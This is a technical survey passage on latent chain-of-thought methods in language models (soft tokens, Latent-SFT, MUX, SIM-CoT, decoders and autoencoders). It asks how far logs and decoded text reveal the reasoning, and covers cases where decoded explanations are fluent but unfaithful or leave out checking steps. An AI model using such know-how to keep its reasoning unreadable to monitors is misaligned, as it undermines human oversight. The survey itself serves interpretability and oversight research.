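Ambiguity also builds up from step to step, because the lists don't show which alternative at one step belongs with which alternative at the next. Twenty steps with three tokens each allow about 3.5 billion different strings, most of them nonsense, and the log doesn't show which string or strings the model was following.

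In some newer designs, a readable list of tokens is less readily available. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) builds on SofT-GRPO but makes its soft tokens with a separate projector instead of the model's output layer, which reduces the computation per step. In Soft Thinking, that output layer produces the ranked list without extra computation. A system that bypasses it may have to use some of the saved computation to produce an equivalent list.

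A soft token that mixes many vocabulary embeddings would be easier to interpret if training determined what those embeddings represent. Latent-SFT attempts this by deriving the mixtures from written reasoning steps.

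## Training latent tokens to match written steps

A written solution can supply a target for each latent token. The developer cuts the solution into spans, pairs each span with a latent token, and trains the model so that each token corresponds to its span. Coconut and CODI have no such pairing, and their training losses apply only to what comes after the latent tokens.

### How tightly a latent token is tied to words

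Pairing a latent token with a span still leaves open what kind of vector the model may use. Developers have tied latent tokens to the vocabulary in three ways, from the strictest to the loosest:

| Constraint | What it guarantees when the model runs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent token must be a weighted average of token embeddings | A log of the weights describes the input exactly | Whether the words in the log restate the span |
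| The latent token may move only a limited way from token embeddings | A maximum distance, but only if the software enforces one | What the movement away from the words stands for |
| A training loss pulls the token's vocabulary projection towards a target, while the vector itself stays free | Nothing, because the loss acts only during training | Whether the projection is accurate on a new question |

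A rule in the software applies to every vector the model produces, while a loss only shapes the model's parameters, using questions that have written solutions. In the four-token toy vocabulary, an averaging rule keeps every latent token inside the square. A model trained only by a loss to stay there could leave the square on an unfamiliar question.

### Mixtures learned from written steps

Latent-SFT, which Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, uses the strictest constraint. Unlike Soft Thinking, it learns its mixtures from spans of written reasoning. The first phase has four steps:

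1. The software cuts the written reasoning into spans of fixed length, two or four tokens in the main experiments, and inserts a placeholder after each.
2. An encoder, which starts as a copy of the language model, reads the text and produces a hidden state at each placeholder. The placeholder can draw only on the written context before it.
3. The software turns this hidden state into a weighted average of token embeddings, as Soft Thinking does.
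4. The language model receives the question and the mixtures so far, and has to predict all the remaining written steps and the answer. A mask hides the earlier written steps, so information about them has to come through the mixtures.

The encoder needs a written solution, which doesn't exist for a new question, so in the second phase the language model learns to produce the mixtures itself. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's weights and the model's predicted distribution. Deng and colleagues add fresh Gumbel noise to the encoder's weights at every training step so that the model doesn't memorise them. With Llama 3.2 1B and two-token spans, removing the noise lowered average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems from 55.8% to 53.2%.

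The fourth step of the first phase trains the mixtures to represent what helps predict the text that follows, which doesn't require representing every token in their own span. In the crossword problem from the first section, a latent token that follows 10 × 3 = 30 needs to convey "30", because the last equation, 30 + 40 = 70, uses it, but doesn't need to convey "10", "×" or "3". A reader who finds only "30" in the log can't tell whether the model multiplied 10 by 3 or got the number some other way.

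The constraint improves accuracy as well as readability. When Deng and colleagues used the raw hidden state as the latent token, the arithmetic average fell from 55.8% to 47.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on the competition-style problems in MATH-500 fell from 79.8% to 67.8%. The mismatch between hidden states and input embeddings that Soft Thinking describes probably caused these drops.

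Deng and colleagues also argue that the mixtures hold several lines of reasoning in superposition. They wrote alternative solutions to the same problems, measured how strongly the latent tokens supported each one, and found that the support was spread over three to four solutions on average. However, alternative solutions to one problem share many numbers. In the paper's example, two of the four solutions contain the step 20 × 0.50 = 10, so a latent token that supports this step counts towards both. The measure therefore shows that the mixtures are compatible with several solutions, but it doesn't show that the model worked through them.

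*Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu et al., 2026) compresses only some of the reasoning. In its main design, a small decoder drafts the next few tokens, and a gate accepts the longest opening stretch that it rates as reliable, up to five tokens. A compressor turns the accepted tokens into one vector. If the gate accepts nothing, the model writes its next token normally.

The compressor is trained only so that the model can predict the text after the removed span, so nothing ties its output to the vocabulary. But the software has the drafted words before it compresses them and could easily log them. The log would show exactly which words went into each vector, though not how much of them the vector retains.

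Compression works especially badly on numbers. Xie and colleagues used the compressor on random spans of two to five tokens in Qwen3-4B's reasoning. Accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school problems with large numbers, fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they left the numbers as text and compressed only the words around them, accuracy was 51.8%.

Latent-SLT, a variant of Latent-SFT, represents each latent token as a mixture, a weighted average of ten token embeddings. At every step, a gate determines whether the model writes one ordinary token or produces a latent token that stands for two or three. As in Latent-SFT, an encoder supplies the mixtures for training, and the model then learns to produce them on its own. A log of a run can include the gate's decisions as well as the weights, so a reader can see how many written tokens each mixture is meant to replace.

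Span boundaries also mattered in training. In the first phase, which tests how well the decoder can continue the reasoning from the mixtures, the decoder scored 86% when a marker followed every span and 27% when single-token spans had no marker.

The gate's training determines how much of the reasoning stays in words. When Xie and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model wrote out 83% of its reasoning positions as ordinary tokens. In a second run, with a penalty for using too few latent tokens, it wrote out 33%. Accuracy was almost the same (77.3% and 77.1%), but the model took half as many steps in the second run.

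### Staying near the token embeddings

A looser approach allows a latent token to leave the exact mixtures but tries to keep it close to the vocabulary. Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, treat a written chain of thought as a path from one token embedding to the next. Their method, GLR, adds a small linear layer to the model that predicts each movement along this path. If *e*(i) is the embedding of the i-th reasoning token, *h*(i−1) the hidden state before it and *g* the added layer, then

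target movement = *e*(i) − *e*(i−1)

next latent token = previous latent token + *g*(*h*(i−1))

The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the target movement. A discount factor reduces the penalty at later positions, so later latent tokens can differ more from the written steps. At inference, the model takes a fixed number of latent steps, such as ten, and then continues in text.

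In principle, a single step of this method resembles a soft token. Predicting the average of the possible outcomes minimises squared error, so after an exact written token, an ideal layer would predict the average of the possible next embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Over several steps, though, errors add up because each step starts from the previous latent token and no part of the software corrects the vector.

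Kumar and colleagues matched each of the trained model's latent tokens to a position in an ordinary written solution and compared it with the token embedding there. After ten latent steps, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) was between 0.98 and 0.99 on three sets of problems, so the vectors were almost at right angles. The researchers also listed the ten vocabulary tokens nearest to each latent token. Fewer than 0.3% of the listed tokens matched a word in the corresponding part of the written solution.

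GLR's loss does not keep its latent tokens near the words. Kumar and colleagues did not intend the tokens to be readable one by one, and found in early tests that training them to predict words made the model worse. They wanted shorter output. For Qwen3-1.7B, the median length of a correct solution on MATH-500 fell from about 2,000 tokens to about 350 steps, although ordinary reasoning was often more accurate when it was allowed enough tokens. The text after the latent steps tends to begin in the middle of the solution, using quantities that a written solution would have introduced earlier.

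DyLaR, a method that Lv, Wang and colleagues presented in *Beyond Tokens* at the AAAI conference in 2026, does enforce a limit. It needs no training. It starts from an ordinary soft token and then adds back some of what the soft token misses:

1. The software computes the soft token from the hidden state, as in Soft Thinking.
2. It subtracts this average from the hidden state. The difference is the residual.
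3. It projects the residual into the vocabulary, which gives a second list of tokens and a second average.
4. It subtracts the second average from the residual and repeats the projection once more.
5. It adds the three averages together, giving the later ones smaller multipliers.

The toy vocabulary shows the effect. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1), which lies outside the square. With the published settings, DyLaR gives the following weights:

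| Token | First list | Second list | Third list | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88% | 61% | 45% | 1.62 |
| 40 | 12% | 38% | 44% | 0.63 |
| plus | 0.2% | 1% | 6% | 0.03 |
| so | 0.03% | 0.7% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.97 | 0.34 | Total 2.31 |

The next input is about (2.19, 0.99). It is closer to the hidden state than the plain soft token, (1.00, 0.76), is, and it lies outside the square because the combined weights add up to more than one. The multipliers for the second and third lists can't exceed 1.10 and 0.41, so the input stays within a loose limit of about one and a half times the length of the longest token embedding from the soft token.

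Everything DyLaR adds back is a mixture of token embeddings, so a log of all three lists describes the input completely. Any part of the hidden state left after the third list never enters the next input.

The meaning of the added words is much less clear, since projection produces a list for any vector. Lv and colleagues did not test whether the words on the second and third lists name something the model later uses. Their printed example also shows only the top token at each step. In the toy example, that token would be "30", and the reader would not see that the weight on "40" had risen from 12% to 27% of the total. The printed trace is mostly fluent but includes fragments such as "we the Sun is not a planet".

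The residual improved accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, DyLaR scored 70.4% on MATH-500 and 36.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA, compared with 68.3% and 29.6% for plain averages. Lv and colleagues also tried scaling the combined weights to add up to one, which puts the input back inside the vocabulary's region. The results were slightly lower but more stable, so using exact mixtures may reduce accuracy only slightly.

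### MUX: a whole step in one distribution

Latent-SFT's targets help predict the later steps. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) instead uses targets that encode the words of the span itself, including their order. The name comes from multiplexing, which means sending several signals over one channel.

To build a target, the software gives each position in the span a weight and adds up the weights of each token. In vector terms, it represents every token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. It then takes a weighted sum:

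target = sum over positions j of *a*(j) × one-hot vector of the token at position j

In the main version, the weights shrink by a constant factor from one position to the next. With a decay of 0.9, the raw weights for five positions are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561. Dividing by their sum gives the final weights:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.244 | 0.220 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.160 |

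In the span "3+3=6", the token "3" occupies positions 1 and 3, so its total weight, or mass, is 0.244 + 0.198 = 0.442. If the two 3s were in positions 1 and 2, their mass would be 0.464. Equal weights of 0.2 would give 0.4 both times:

| Span | Mass of "3" | Mass of "+" | Mass of "=" | Mass of "6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3=6, decay 0.9 | 0.442 | 0.220 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| 33+=6, decay 0.9 | 0.464 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
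| 6=3+3, decay 0.9 | 0.358 | 0.178 | 0.220 | 0.244 |
| Any of the three, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The masses always add up to one, so each target is a point on the vocabulary simplex. During training, the software projects the latent token into the vocabulary and compares the result with the target. With *m*(k) for the target mass of token k and *q*(k) for its projected probability, the loss for one latent token is

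KL divergence = sum over k of *m*(k) log(*m*(k) / *q*(k))

The full training loss also includes the ordinary loss on the answer and a version of CODI's comparison at the end of the reasoning.

Training uses the projection only to compute the loss. When the model runs, it feeds its latent vectors back without projecting them, and they can lie anywhere in the vector space. Two vectors with nearly the same projection can still differ in ways that affect later computation, so even a perfect reading of the projection might miss some of the information in the vector.

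In most of the experiments, the model has six latent tokens. If a solution has fewer than six steps, the spare tokens get no target of their own, and any words a reader decodes from them don't correspond to a step. If a solution has more than six steps, the software merges neighbouring steps into longer spans.

### When a target determines its span exactly

A reader who knows the span's length and the position weights can sometimes work backwards from a target to the exact span. In the example, "3" has a mass of 0.442, and only the weights of positions 1 and 3 add up to that. The masses of "+", "=" and "6" determine the remaining positions in the same way.

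This works for every span of a given length if, and only if, no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. Suleymanzade and colleagues express the condition as a gap:

gap = smallest value of | sum over j of *c*(j) *a*(j) |

Each *c*(j) is 1 if position j belongs only to the first set, −1 if it belongs only to the second, and 0 if it belongs to both or neither. At least one *c*(j) is not zero. If the gap is greater than zero, a token's mass always determines its positions. If the gap is zero, two sets of positions have equal weight, and a token could occupy either without changing the target.

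Equal weights fail this test because any two positions have the same weight. Some decay factors fail too. With a decay of (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, the first position weighs exactly as much as the second and third together, so the spans "3 6 6" and "6 3 3" both give 50% "3" and 50% "6".

Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that this can't happen with a decay of 0.9, or with any other rational number between 0 and 1. For two sets of positions to have equal weight, the decay factor would have to be a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and the only non-zero rational numbers that can be roots of such a polynomial are 1 and −1. They also tested two other families of weights, one based on a sine curve and one on averaged cosines, which keep the gap above zero for all but a finite number of settings, subject to a limit on the cosine frequencies.

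Needing to know the span's length is a real restriction. A span of one "7" and a span of three "7"s have the same distribution, with all the probability on "7". The written solution provides the length during training, but a reader has to infer it on a new question.

### From the target to the model's own output

The proof concerns the target, which the software computes from a written solution. A trained model's distribution only approximates this target. Suleymanzade and colleagues show that if every entry of the distribution is within half the gap of the corresponding entry in the true target, the nearest target is still the right one, and the reader recovers the span exactly.

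For five positions and a decay of 0.9, the smallest gap is about 0.004, between a token at positions 2 and 5 (mass 0.380) and one at positions 3 and 4 (mass 0.376). Each probability therefore has to be accurate to about 0.002. The gap shrinks rapidly as spans get longer. For eleven positions, it is about 0.000004, so the tolerance is about 0.000002. This is still larger than the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic and, according to the paper, is enough for the span lengths in its experiments. But a neural network's prediction errors are usually far larger than rounding errors.

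The training loss also penalizes order mistakes only slightly. Suppose the target is "3+3=6" and the model outputs 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which has the right tokens but no information about their order. The KL divergence is only 0.009 nats. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, guarantees exact recovery only if the divergence is below about 0.000009 nats, roughly a thousand times smaller, though a model with a higher loss might still be accurate enough.

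Uncertainty about the next step causes a larger problem. Suppose that half of the training solutions to similar questions begin with "3+3=6" and the other half with "3*2=6". If the model can't tell which to expect, the output with the lowest average loss is the average of the two targets:

| Token | 3 | + | * | 2 | = | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for 3+3=6 | 0.442 | 0.220 | 0 | 0 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
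| Target for 3*2=6 | 0.244 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Average | 0.343 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.178 | 0.160 |

The average has six different tokens, so it can't be the target of any five-token span. It is about 0.11 away from each of the two real targets. A reader could still list the likely tokens, but the exact decoding procedure no longer applies. Merging steps at random has a similar effect, because the software draws new boundaries during training and the same latent token gets different targets for the same solution.

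In practice, a reader can guess without such precision that the tokens "3", "3", "+", "=" and "6" stand for "3+3=6" rather than "33+=6". But the reader then infers the order partly from knowing arithmetic, not from the latent token. Suleymanzade and colleagues warn that decoded tokens are approximate and that users shouldn't treat them as ground truth. Their tests on trained models, which a later section covers, count how many of a span's tokens appear near the top of the projection and don't require the exact text.

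### Preventing latent homogenisation

Targets for individual steps also address latent homogenisation, in which the latent tokens of one chain become nearly identical. SIM-CoT, which presents a method with an attached decoder, reports this problem in models trained only on the end of the reasoning.

Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that when their loss is low enough, the vectors for different spans cannot be nearly identical. Different spans have different targets, so if each projection is close to its own target, the projections must differ from one another. Nearly identical vectors would have nearly identical projections, so the vectors must differ too.

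To put numbers on this, let *D* be the smallest difference between any two targets in the chain, measured by adding up the differences in all their entries. Let δ be an upper limit on the average KL divergence, and *n* the number of latent tokens with targets. If δ is less than *D*²/8, then

average squared distance between latent tokens ≥ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((*D* − 2√(2δ)) / (*S C*))²

Here *S* is the most that the unembedding matrix, divided by the projection temperature, can stretch a vector, and *C* depends only on the size of the vocabulary. For a chain with the two spans "3+3=6" and "6+2=8", *D* is 0.88, and the guarantee holds if the average loss is below about 0.098 nats. For two spans that differ only in the order of two tokens, such as "3+3=6" and "33+=6", *D* is 0.044 and the loss has to be below about 0.0002. If a solution repeats a step exactly, *D* is zero and the guarantee doesn't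 apply. Even when the guarantee applies, a large *S* can make the guaranteed distance small.

Distinct latent tokens can still be irrelevant to the answer. The paper gives two further theorems about attention, the mechanism by which a position in a transformer draws on earlier ones. One shows that matching the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, as CODI does, doesn't by itself force the model to attend to its latent tokens at all. The other shows that MUX's loss preserves such attention if the model would already attend to the exact targets and the real latent tokens stay close enough to them. Experiments have to test whether both conditions hold in a given model.

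### Several candidates in one latent token

The same kind of target can represent a set of alternatives instead of a sequence. Suleymanzade and colleagues used this for search problems, where a solver has to track many possibilities at once. Each latent token's target gives equal weight to every possibility at that step, which is suitable because a set has no order.

In one task, minimum non-negative sum (MNNS), the model must put a plus or minus sign in front of each of four numbers to get the smallest total that isn't negative. For 2, 5, 3 and 4, the answer is 0, because 2 + 5 − 3 − 4 = 0. After two numbers, the possible partial sums are 7, 3, −3 and −7, so the second latent token's target gives each a probability of 25%. A written chain of the same length would follow only one of these sums.

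The other task is a version of the Game of 24. The model gets five cards with values from 1 to 5 and has to decide whether they can make 24 using addition, subtraction and multiplication, applied from left to right. For example, the cards 2, 4, 3, 1 and 1 can make 24 because 2 × 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 24. Half of the problems have a solution, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | MNNS | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
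| Answer without reasoning | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Written reasoning | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| CoT2 (an earlier method that also trains on distributions over tokens) | 98.9% | 85.0% |
| MUX | 99.6% | 88.7% |

These results suggest that training can produce useful superposition when the targets require it. Suleymanzade and colleagues used tiny models, with two layers and vectors of 32 numbers, and trained them from scratch for each task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found superposition in Coconut under similar special conditions. Suleymanzade and colleagues also prove that suitable latent tokens for a complete parallel search exist, but they construct the tokens by hand and don't show that a transformer of a given size would learn them.

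Using the target in two ways makes the output ambiguous. In arithmetic, a latent token with probability mass on "3", "+", "=" and "6" stands for one equation, while in the search tasks, a latent token with mass on 7, 3, −3 and −7 stands for four alternatives. Both projections have the same form, so the reader has to know which convention the training used. If a model learned both conventions, or mixed them because it was uncertain, its token lists would have no clear interpretation.

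### What the targets contribute to accuracy

MUX outperformed the other latent methods in all 32 of the paper's comparisons on arithmetic problems. In further experiments with Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on GSM8k rose from 32.7% when none of the six latent tokens had a target to 48.2% when all six did. The number of latent steps stayed the same, so the gain came from the targets, not extra computation. CODI's comparison at the end of the reasoning also helped, raising accuracy from 48.7% without it to about 57% in the full system.

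Preserving the order of the words had a smaller effect:

| Position weights | Accuracy on GSM8k |
|---|---|
| Constant decay of 0.9 | 57.2% |
| Sine curve | 55.2% |
| Averaged cosines | 55.0% |
| Equal | 54.2% |

The three-point gap between decaying and equal weights is larger than the typical variation between training runs, about half a point in the main experiments. On two of the three other test sets, the gap was less than one point. Suleymanzade and colleagues suggest that order matters little here because the training solutions are short equations, such as 60/2=30, whose order is easy to guess. They checked this by training a small network to reconstruct spans from exact targets. It recovered some spans even from equal weights, but did better with weights that preserve order.

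Losing word order is a bigger problem in natural language. With equal weights, "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than A" have the same target. *A*-Thought-V2* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses equal weights, in much larger models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. It keeps some reasoning steps as text and compresses each of the others into one latent token, whose target is the average of the one-hot vectors of the step's tokens. Its selection rule mostly compresses steps that check, correct or reconsider earlier work, which someone auditing the reasoning might particularly want to read.

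The 27-billion-parameter model averaged 93.9% accuracy, compared with 92.9% after ordinary training on the same solutions, and its responses were 16% shorter. During training, the input at each latent position is the average of the step's token embeddings, an exact mixture with known weights. But when the model runs, the input is the previous hidden state instead, so there is no known mixture to log.

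## Adding a decoder that writes out each latent token

A decoder, either a second language model or the same model in another mode, turns each latent token into a sentence or an equation. It writes the words one at a time, so it doesn't need MUX's position weights to preserve their order. The reasoning uses only the latent vectors.

### How SIM-CoT trains its latent tokens

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, added a decoder to existing systems such as Coconut and CODI. Training on one problem works like this:

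1. The main model reads the question and produces a fixed number of latent tokens, feeding each hidden state back as the next input.
2. The software pairs the first latent token with the first written step, the second with the second, and so on. (With Coconut's two latent tokens per step, each pair stands for one step.)
3. The decoder, which has the same architecture as the main model, receives one latent token and predicts the words of its step in order. It gets neither the question nor the other latent tokens.
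4. The main model writes the answer after its last latent token.
5. The training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors and the errors in the answer.

With *z*(k) for the k-th latent token and *y*(k,t) for the t-th word of step k:

step loss = − sum over k and t of log *P*(*y*(k,t) given *z*(k) and the earlier words of step k)

total loss = *a* × step loss + *b* × answer loss

The constants *a* and *b* set the balance. The gradient of the step loss, which shows how to change each number to reduce the loss, passes through the decoder into the latent token and then into the main model. If the decoder writes "3 + 4" where the solution has "3 × 4", training changes both the decoder and the latent token, making the multiplication easier to read from the token. The decoder can be removed after training, so the model needs no more computation to run than it did without one.

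A low step loss doesn't require the vector to contain the whole step. In the earlier problem about Ana's pens, the first step is 3 × 4 = 12. During training, the decoder receives the correct earlier words before it predicts each new one. With invented probabilities, the vector's contribution might look like this:

| Word to predict | Probability without the vector | Probability with it | Reduction in loss (nats) |
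|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 2.94 |
| × | 30% | 95% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 8% | 95% | 2.47 |
| = | 97% | 99% | 0.02 |
| 12 | 98% | 99% | 0.01 |

The decoder can work out "12" from "3 × 4 =" by itself, so the vector can omit the result with almost no increase in the step loss. A correctly decoded equation therefore doesn't show that the main model had already computed 12, which it needs for the next step.

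Wei and colleagues also kept the decoder after training to inspect the reasoning. For a problem about a watermelon harvest, the latent tokens decoded to the correct solution: 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21. The model keeps producing latent tokens after it reaches the answer, and these decode to repeats of the answer. The published figures omit these repeats.

### Evidence for latent homogenisation

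Wei and colleagues built SIM-CoT to prevent latent homogenisation, which they had found while giving Coconut more latent steps. Accuracy generally improved up to four steps. With a fifth, training became unstable and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. They compared failed and successful models by the average distance between latent tokens and by the average distance from the latent tokens to the centre of the vocabulary, the mean of all token embeddings:

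| Model | Distance between latent tokens | Distance to the vocabulary's centre |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, 1 latent step | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| Coconut, 5 latent steps, successful | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| Coconut, 5 latent steps, failed | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| With SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

In the failed model, the latent tokens were nearly identical and had drifted away from the vocabulary. Their projections were mostly numbers and had lost nearly all the operators, such as + and −, that are needed to reconstruct a calculation.

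SIM-CoT's loss directly penalises identical latent tokens. If all the latent tokens in a chain were identical, the decoder would have to make the same prediction for every step. With *n* different steps, its average loss per step would be at least log *n*, which is 0.69 nats for two steps and 1.39 for four.

The distances describe the failure well but are weaker evidence about its cause. One five-step Coconut run succeeded with well-separated vectors and no decoder, so a lack of step-level training doesn't always lead to collapse. The stronger evidence is that Coconut broke down with 8 or 16 latent tokens while SIM-CoT remained stable. SIM-CoT also raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%.

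### Predicting vectors that a decoder can already read

SIM-CoT trains the decoder and the latent tokens together. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, instead built the decoder first, froze it, and then trained a reasoning model to produce vectors that it could turn into sentences. They tried two kinds of vector:

- A semantic embedding encodes a single step, and the decoder has to reproduce it. With GPT-2, it reproduced 98.5% of unseen GSM8k steps exactly.
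- A contextual embedding encodes the question and all the steps so far, and the decoder has to write the next step.

A contextual embedding can leave part of the reasoning to the decoder. For example, the embedding could encode "3 boxes of 4 pens", and the decoder could do the multiplication.

The reasoning model learns to predict the next vector. Its main loss measures how well the frozen decoder writes the correct next step from that vector. Hwang and colleagues avoided training on squared distance alone because that would teach the model to predict an average of several valid next steps.

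The system can run in two modes. In continuous mode, it feeds each predicted vector straight back in, and decoding is optional. In discretised mode, it decodes the vector into a sentence, encodes that sentence again, and feeds back the resulting vector. All information passed between steps then goes through the text, so later steps depend on the decoded words much as they do in a written chain of thought.

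On GSM8k, the best discretised version scored 40.3%, the best continuous version 38.3%, and written reasoning 43.4%. Discretised mode was also less affected by added noise, but it saved much less computation than continuous mode. On a block-stacking task with long solutions, discretised mode took 52 billion operations per problem, continuous mode 29 billion, and written reasoning 59 billion.

In continuous mode, the decoded sentences can be fluent and still fail to support the answer. One test question was why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options included "have fun" and "catching fish". The decoded steps describe fishing as something people do for fun or because they enjoy the outdoors, but the model then answers "catching fish". Hwang and colleagues also decoded hidden states from the middle layers, using a tool they call SentenceLens, and found a sentence about fish as a source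 of food. GPT-4o graded the decoded chains lower than written ones, and soundness was their weakest point.

### Using one model to reason and explain

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SELR, which has no separate decoder. It uses the same parameters to reason and to explain that reasoning, in separate passes. In the first pass, the model reads the question, produces latent tokens as Coconut does, and writes the answer. In the second, it receives the latent tokens and an instruction to explain, but not the question, and writes out the reasoning. Training minimizes the sum of the losses from both passes.

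The explanation can cover one latent token at a time or the whole chain at once. For arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues started with one latent token per step and later switched to six latent tokens that together represent the whole solution.

They also compared SELR with Heima, an earlier system for answering questions about images. Both use three latent tokens, which stand for a summary of the question, a caption of the image and the reasoning. Heima has a separate decoder for each token, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, while SELR uses one 3-billion-parameter model for everything. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how closely the decoded texts matched reference texts. The best SELR version scored higher than Heima on summaries (4.30 vs. 4.1), captions (3.27 vs. 2.7) and reasoning (3.42 vs. 3.2).

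SELR's advantage on the reasoning text is small, and Heima scored slightly higher there on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing parameters, because Heima trains its decoders afterwards, whereas SELR's explanation loss shapes the latent tokens themselves.

### Compressing written solutions with an autoencoder

*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents NF-CoT, which generates computer programs. It starts with an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a written solution, on average 385 tokens long, into 64 vectors, and a decoder network reconstructs the text from them. Tu and colleagues then freeze the autoencoder and train a language model to generate such vectors from the problem alone.

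These vectors are hard to predict directly, so a normalising flow first converts them into an easier form. A normalising flow is a series of functions that the software can run in reverse, so the conversion loses no information. The language model predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each converted vector *u*, based on the problem and the earlier vectors, and draws the vector at random:

*u*(i) = μ(i) + σ(i) × noise

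The model draws latent tokens from a known distribution, so it can calculate the probability of a whole chain of them, which reinforcement learning requires. To read a chain, the software reverses the conversion and passes the result to the frozen decoder.

In one test problem, "fibfib", each number is the sum of the previous three. Three draws of latent tokens led to three correct programs. One kept three running values, one stored the whole sequence in a list, and one used recursion with a cache. The decoded text described the right approach each time. But the text for the first program gave the ordinary Fibonacci formula, F(n) = F(n−1) + F(n−2), while the program itself added three terms. The decoder may have filled in the more familiar formula.

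### Fluent text from little information

A decoder is a language model, so it can write plausible reasoning even when the vector contains very little information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on decoders that describe the hidden states of ordinary language models. In one task, a text mentioned a country and the decoder had to name the country's currency. Across six such tasks, the best decoding method for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, and the same model also scored 64% when it received only the text. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better (68% against 61%). When the decoder had learned facts that the target model had not, it often used them in its answers.

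SIM-CoT and SELR limit such guesswork by withholding the question from the decoder, but the latent tokens may themselves contain the question. Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the input text from hidden states, and answers based on the rebuilt text were about as good as the decoder's on most tasks. A decoder for latent tokens could likewise recover the question and solve it from scratch. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a riskier design, in which the model reconstructs its hidden reasoning from the question, the latent tokens and the answer, so it could work backwards from the answer.

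Accurate decoding doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the decoded content. Suppose the decoder uses only the first half of each latent token's numbers, and the answer depends only on the second half. The decoder loss and the answer loss can both be low, but editing the first half would change the text without changing the answer.

Zhao and colleagues argue that sharing parameters ties the explanation to the computation. As evidence, they report a consistency score, which is GPT-4o's rating from 0 to 1 of how well the decoded text agreed with the model's final answer. The score averaged about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.26 for wrong ones. They conclude that the text reflects genuine reasoning rather than generic filler.

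The same gap could appear if the text had no influence on the answer. Suppose each question has three options. The decoded text supports the correct option half the time and each wrong option a quarter of the time, whatever the model answers. A correct answer then agrees with the text in 50% of cases and a wrong answer in 25%. The score is therefore good evidence that the text is related to the question, but it can't show that the answer came from the reasoning in the text.

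Zhao and colleagues report a case where the decoded text is correct but the model's answer is wrong. A ship sails from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the question is how long the return takes. The decoded steps are 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5, but the model answered 2. The decoder had no access to the question, so numbers such as 10 and 6 must have come from the latent tokens, which therefore contained the information for a correct solution. Zhao and colleagues accordingly say that "self-explainable" doesn't guarantee full transparency.

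Tu and colleagues go further, calling NF-CoT's decoded text a qualitative probe, useful for seeing which general approach a program will take, rather than a faithful explanation. Their noise test supports this caution. When they added enough noise to point the latent tokens in almost unrelated directions (a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the originals), most programs changed in wording, but the share of correct programs fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. They conclude that the latent tokens determine which solution the model writes, not whether it succeeds. If so, the details that make a program correct probably come mainly from the problem statement.

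### Choices for a builder

| Design | Input to the decoder | Parameters | Text per latent token | Do decoding errors train the reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT | One latent token | Separate | One step, or half a step with Coconut | Yes |
| Sentence prediction | One latent token | Separate, frozen | One sentence | Yes, through the frozen decoder |
| SELR | One latent token or the whole chain | Shared | One step, or a share of the whole solution | Yes |
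| NF-CoT | All 64 latent tokens | Separate, frozen | About six written tokens | No, they train only the autoencoder |

A larger decoder isn't always better. With Llama 3.2 1B as the main model, SIM-CoT scored 56.1% with a 1B decoder, 50.4% with a 3B decoder and 50.0% with an 8B decoder. CODI, which has no decoder, scored 52.7%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders represent information differently from the main model, which makes training harder. However, a model in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) did better with a 3B decoder than with a 1B one, though its decoder could also turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution. For oversight, the safest starting point is the smallest decoder that reliably reproduces the steps, because a smaller decoder has less knowledge to guess with.

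Sharing parameters between reasoning and explaining saves memory, since there is no second model to store. It doesn't make an explanation truthful, because the two are still separate passes with different inputs. The advantage of a separate, frozen decoder is that it decodes a given vector the same way while the main model changes. Keeping either kind of decoder running would give a monitor text to inspect, but would use some of the computation that latent reasoning saves.

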